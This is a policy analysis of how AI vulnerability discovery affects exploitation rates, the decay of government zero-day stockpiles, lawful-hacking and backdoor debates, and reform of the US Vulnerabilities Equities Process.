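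Even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited rises with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 records imply about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 884 in all of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). CISA's shorter list had gained 324 flaws by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 reported for 2025 in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). But exploitation was already rising. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Exploitation is therefore increasing, though more slowly than discovery and no faster than before the surge.

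Flaws found by AI don't seem to attract more attacks than others. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. However, the sample includes only disclosed flaws, and criminals who find a flaw with AI don't report having done so.

The evidence on speed looks contradictory at first. The table includes a measure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which Lbath and colleagues cite.

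| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA's list, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days (each year, 2022–2025) | 2 to 5 days (2026, records to mid-July) |
| Garrity | Median time from CVE record to evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of the record | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
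| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018–2019) | −7 days (2025) |

Mandiant's figure is negative because it is a mean that includes zero-days. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it, the mean is about −7 days, even though most attacks came after the patch. The mean had already fallen to five days by 2023, before AI was finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain most of the drop.

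The fall from 120 to 80 days that Garrity reports is more recent, but it doesn't seem to come from faster attacks on new flaws. Attackers began using about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of their publication, close to his figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). The change must therefore be mostly among flaws that attackers start using later. Lbath and colleagues exclude such flaws if CISA lists them after more than 90 days.

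Rapid7 reported that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). One quarter can't show a trend, and a high share in the first week is expected if the median time to exploitation is two to five days. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the vulnerability record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

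Attackers who already knew how to break in have been using AI to do it faster. Attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025, according to a count by the security company CrowdStrike that CSIS cites. Most of these attacks used familiar methods, and Recorded Future (2026), which tracks hacking groups, found the same in the first half of 2026.

### Are defenders coping, or have attackers not started?

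Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady figures. Defenders may be keeping up with the increase in flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale.

Effective defences and unchanged attacker habits could produce the same data. If attackers try to use 1,000 new flaws within a month of publication, and prompt updates and other defences stop them in 800 cases, the lists of exploited flaws gain 200 entries. The lists also gain 200 if attackers keep to their old habits and try only 200 flaws, and nothing stops them. Defences are working under heavy pressure in the first case but are untested in the second, where attacks could multiply as soon as attackers change their habits.

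To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many attacks failed and which tools the attackers used. Victims seldom know either, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

Large attacks could also happen without changing these figures much, because the lists count flaws, not victims. A flaw adds one entry whether a gang uses it against ten companies or 10,000 dental practices. The harm Chauvin fears most could therefore grow while the exploited share stayed at 1.4%. Counts of victims would be better evidence, especially counts that include small organizations, which often have nobody to notice or report an attack.

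The lists don't even include every exploited flaw. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list.

The timing of the data also leaves room for doubt. Garrity's figures and the 2026 median from Lbath and colleagues stop before GLM-5.3 was available to download. The later counts run into November and cover only the first few months after its release. Garrity thinks the data so far show that people have exaggerated the danger, but he says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with discovery. Attackers often take months or years to start using a flaw, so they may not yet have tried to use most of those published in 2026.

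## What becomes of secret stockpiles when anyone can search?

A secret exploit keeps its full value only until someone else finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maker. RAND's study implied that outsiders find and publish about 6% of the flaws in a stockpile each year (Lbath and colleagues cite 5.7%). The estimate comes from a time when people searched by hand or with fuzzers.

### How fast a stockpile would shrink

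Suppose an agency holds 100 exploits and adds no more. If outsiders find and publish 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, about 75 exploits would still be secret after five years. At 50% a year, only about three would be. Nobody has measured the current rate, so 50% is an example. The table shows how many of the 100 would remain secret at different rates.

| Share lost each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
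|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94 | 75 | 56 |
| 20% | 80 | 33 | 11 |
| 50% | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% of the easy half, 10% of the hard half | 50 | 30 | 17 |

In the bottom row, half the flaws are easy for AI to find and half are hard. The agency loses 50 exploits in the first year, the same as in the uniform 50% case, but after five years it has nearly ten times as many left as in that case. Real stockpiles are probably mixed too, since even before AI, some of the exploits RAND studied lasted many times longer than others.

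An agency can't assume that its oldest secret flaws are hard to find. A flaw may have survived for 20 years because fuzzers couldn't reach it and no expert read the file containing it. A model that reads every file could find it on the first day. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was like this.

Software makers also make exploits useless when they find and fix flaws in their own products. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) points out that the 271 Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed after using Mythos Preview "will never again be available to attackers". If an agency had an exploit for one of these flaws, it can no longer use it on people who update their browsers, but only the agencies know whether they lost any.

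Cheap search also helps an agency replace the exploits it loses. To keep 100 in stock, it would have to replace about six a year at the old rate of rediscovery and 50 a year at the higher one. At $1 million each, that would cost $6 million or $50 million a year, compared with the NSA's 2013 budget of $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities. But if AI cut the cost of an exploit to $100,000, replacing 50 would cost only $5 million. The agency could also keep fewer in reserve and develop them as needed. Faster rediscovery therefore hurts an agency badly only if new flaws also become hard to find, or if it needs an exploit immediately and has none ready.

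### When several people ask the same question

Under the Linux developers' rule, people should treat any bug they find with AI as already public. This makes sense if anyone else can find the same bug by asking the same model. If outsiders find 5.7% of secret flaws a year, the chance that they find a given one during the usual 90 days of secrecy is about 1.4%. At 50% a year, it is about 16%. The Linux rule amounts to assuming a chance close to 100%, which is probably too high for subtle bugs but may be realistic for those a model finds on most attempts.

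Maintainers see this overlap. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) lists duplicate reports among curl's problems and attributes them to more than one person running the same tools.

The PHP flaw of October 2026, which three parties reported within six weeks, shows how quickly different people can now find the same bug. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *The Hackening* that the bug was 14 years old and that somebody had noticed it in 2024, but nobody thought it significant. In 2026 several people used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify it as critical. On the Friday before the fix, one of the original researchers told Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes ready-built software, that something was coming up in PHP. That night his team found the same flaw by asking a leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Amazon dated the first attacks to the next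 day.

Lorenc's team had a hint, which matters because people who know that a serious flaw exists will keep searching after others would have given up. PHP was also an obvious target, and the case became famous partly because so many people found the same flaw. The case is good evidence of how quickly a second party can find a flaw, but not of how often that happens.

But hints are hard to avoid. The PHP Foundation announced two critical fixes in advance so that website owners could prepare, but this also showed attackers where to look. An agency also gives a hint whenever a target notices a break-in, even if the target can't tell which flaw the agency used.

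There is no sign that any agency knew about the PHP flaw, but one that had known since 2012 could have used it for 14 years and then lost it within weeks. The flaw would still have had some use afterwards, since many servers run old versions of PHP.

An agency could estimate the risk that others will find a flaw it keeps secret by running a public model on the software itself. Suppose the model finds the flaw in two of 100 runs. Someone else who makes 50 runs then has a 64% chance of finding it, if the runs are independent. Even if the agency's test finds nothing, others may still find the flaw. If the true chance is one in 1,000 per run, the agency will probably miss it in 100 runs, but if 20 other groups make 50 runs each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%. The agency would also have to repeat the test with every new model.

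### Could software become too secure for lawful hacking?

Matthew Green, a cryptography professor, said in August 2026 that he was pleased that software may become much harder to break into if the defenders' searches succeed, but that he worried about how governments would react.

In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned that encryption could keep investigators from reading conversations and data, a complaint usually called "going dark". In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, asked for "responsible encryption", which would let investigators in when a judge approved. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, notes that the evidence for the problem was weak. The FBI had said it couldn't open about 7,800 phones in 2017, but the true number was far lower.

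Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that governments turned to hacking tools when encryption stopped them from reading suspects' phones, and that this created a market for exploits. The FBI's purchase of a way into a single iPhone in 2016 is a well-known example. As long as investigators could buy access, they had less need for a law that forced companies to provide it.

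Green thinks AI will close this route because companies can use it to search their code continuously and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. He expects major software to run out of remotely exploitable flaws, probably within about two years. Agencies would then press companies or legislatures for built-in access, often called a backdoor. He considers this dangerous because a foreign state could find and use the same backdoor, just as defenders were finally learning to protect their systems.

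The forecast depends first on whether flaws run out, and public records show no sign of this yet. Programmers also keep adding code, much of it now written with AI. Green's case is strongest for the core software of phones, which changes more slowly than the apps that run on it. Apple and Google can afford to search that software constantly, and phone-hacking tools depend heavily on flaws in it.

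ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the argument, describes mixed reactions from experts. Researcher Luna Tong sees a "gold rush" in bug discovery now but expects scarcity later. If she is right, agencies could have more exploits than ever for a while, then face a shortage.

The shortage may be further off. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, estimates that for every AI-found bug reported, about 20 go unreported. If the people who found those 20 mean to use or sell them, governments will have plenty to buy.

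But many bugs are unreported only because of a backlog. For each flaw Anthropic had reported to maintainers by early November, it had more than six suspected flaws still unreported, and it intends to report those that prove real. One report is also enough to end an exploit for everyone who holds it. If ten groups find the same flaw in a popular phone and only one reports it, the maker can still fix it. Kashfi's ratio would therefore protect exploits for neglected software, where searches rarely overlap, better than exploits for iPhones.

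Kashfi's estimate also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. An agency's exploit can keep working for years after a rival finds the same flaw, because the rival has no reason to report it either. The agency sees no change, but by keeping the flaw secret it now protects the rival's access as well as its own.

Green's forecast is about remote attacks, but police often have the phone in their hands. In October 2026, Schneier on Security (2026) cited a 404 Media report about Magnet Forensics, which sells the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey to police. The company had found a way around an iPhone feature that restarts the phone into a more secure state after 72 hours without use. So lawful hacking still worked two months after Green's warning, at least on seized phones. But one new technique is weak evidence about the next two years, and publicity gives Apple a reason to look for the flaw.

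Even a severe shortage of exploits wouldn't make backdoors inevitable. Investigators can use records of who contacted whom, stolen passwords, informants and security cameras. Legislatures have also heard the "going dark" warning for more than a decade. Still, a shortage would create real pressure for backdoors, and AI would do little to stop one that the law required. A model might well detect it in a company's code, but the company would already know it was there. AI would mostly help outsiders find it, which makes Green's warning about foreign states more serious.

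### Will holders use their exploits before they expire?

If a stockpile is about to lose its value, its owner may want to use it quickly. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, written by someone without much background in security, raised this possibility in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It suggests that holders may have only a short time before the new model's users find and fix the stockpiled flaws, which would make this an unusually dangerous period even if nobody attacked with AI.

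The post also gives three reasons to doubt this. Mythos Preview may not find the kinds of flaws that make the most valuable exploits. An important target may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that waiting still makes sense. And a holder who expects to get a powerful model soon may care less about losing the old exploits.

Suppose an agency can use an exploit only once and must decide whether to use it now or wait for a better target. Using it today on an ordinary target is worth one point. Each year that the flaw stays secret, there is a 20% chance that a target worth ten points will appear. If none does, the agency waits another year. Waiting is worth about 7.7 points if the yearly chance of exposure is 5.7%, and about 1.7 points if it is 50%, so the agency should wait in both cases. It should use the exploit at once only if the yearly chance of exposure is above about 64%.

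The answer changes if the important target is worth three points instead of ten. Waiting is then worth 2.3 points at the old rate but only 0.5 at the 50% rate, so the agency should use the exploit now. This suggests that spies saving an exploit for a crisis will mostly keep waiting, while criminals, who gain about as much from one victim as from another, will hurry, though they already had little reason to wait.

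The ease of replacing exploits is less reassuring than the post implies. Holders would no longer panic about losing an exploit, but they would also have no reason to save one, so attacks could become more common even if nobody is rushing to use exploits before a deadline.

The public data show no obvious rush to use up zero-days. If many holders had started doing so in April, a larger share of exploited flaws should have been attacked on or before the day they became public. In VulnCheck's figures, that share fell in the first half of 2026. This evidence is limited because the period includes less than three months after the announcement, and successful spying rarely appears in such lists. The forum discussion also raised the possibility that well-informed agencies saw the change coming, in which case some may have started using theirs earlier.

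### What agencies are doing with the new models

The best-documented fact is that the NSA has a formal role in testing AI. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process run by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure how capable models are at hacking. The newsletter mainly criticizes the order for not addressing how the flaws that models find will reach defenders.

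Accounts of the agencies' use of Mythos Preview are harder to check. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an online digest of intelligence news, reported in April that the NSA, CISA and parts of the Defense Department had received briefings on the model before Anthropic announced it. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the digest predicted that this would complicate any sharing of intelligence. It also reported that Morgan Adamski, a former senior NSA official, had warned that the government would soon have to discuss whether to disclose the vulnerabilities the model finds or keep them for attacks.

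According to reports in June, the NSA had tested Mythos on its own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that testing of Mythos had found flaws in secret systems, and presented this as government confirmation of the model's strength. The government has not published a list of the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were or how many were already known.

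Testing one's own systems for defense can also reveal flaws useful for attack, because secret networks run a good deal of commercial software. If the NSA finds a flaw in a product that its targets also use, it can report the flaw to the maker, or it can protect its own machines another way and keep the flaw secret for its own use. No public evidence shows that it has kept secret any flaw it found with Mythos Preview.

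China may gain from AI discovery without running a model itself, because companies that sell software there must report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. In April, Microsoft found more than 200 serious bugs in SharePoint. A company that found that many vulnerabilities in a product it sold in China would have to report them all to the ministry, most of them months before it could release a fix. As software makers search their own code faster, the Chinese state learns about more unfixed flaws.

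### Can officials still decide one flaw at a time?

In September 2026 Jason Healey and Daniel called for the United States to move beyond its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They argued that AI will soon find so many flaws that the government needs a different way to decide which ones to keep secret. Daniel oversaw the process under President Obama.

Healey has studied the process for a decade. At a hacker conference in 2016, he asked the audience how many vulnerabilities they thought the NSA had stockpiled. According to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), most people guessed hundreds, some guessed thousands, and nobody chose Healey's own estimate of dozens, which is few enough for a committee to discuss one by one.

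The government's process for reviewing flaws would struggle with thousands of them. Officials probably reviewed only about 32 new flaws in 2023. An agency that used AI to find 1,000 in a year would have to submit about four every working day, and the other agencies would have five days to respond to each. Officials would either fall behind or approve the recommendations without much thought.

The yearly review of flaws kept secret would also come too late. At the old rate of rediscovery, outsiders would have published about one in 18 of them by the next review, but at 50% a year they would have published half. Officials also have to consider how likely anyone else is to find a flaw, and if an agency found it with a widely available model, others are usually very likely to find it.

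Rapid7 has also called for updates to the equities process as part of a wider set of reforms. Hathaway, in a paper presented in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), describes a growing tension between the government's interests in attack and defence. Hathaway argues that disclosure should become a coordinated national and international effort involving software makers, the operators of important systems and emergency response teams.

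A simple reform would be to disclose at once any flaw that a public model can find, and have the committee review only the rest. This would fit the Linux rule, and agencies would give up little, since they would probably lose most of those exploits soon anyway. But sending software makers thousands more reports might do little good while they already have so many to handle. An agency that wanted its disclosures to protect people would have to check and rank each flaw, and preferably supply a patch.

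The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, created under the June executive order, does part of that work by collecting and sharing information about AI-found flaws. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes it as one of several new options for companies that want to share such information. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the government can keep pace only if its departments agree on which flaws to fix first. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

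Gold Eagle also raises the equities problem in a new form. The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense jointly run the clearinghouse, and Defense includes the NSA and Cyber Command. A company that reports an unfixed flaw may therefore be telling a department whose hackers could exploit it. No public evidence shows that they have exploited flaws reported this way, but companies have more reason to share their worst flaws if the rules clearly forbid such use.
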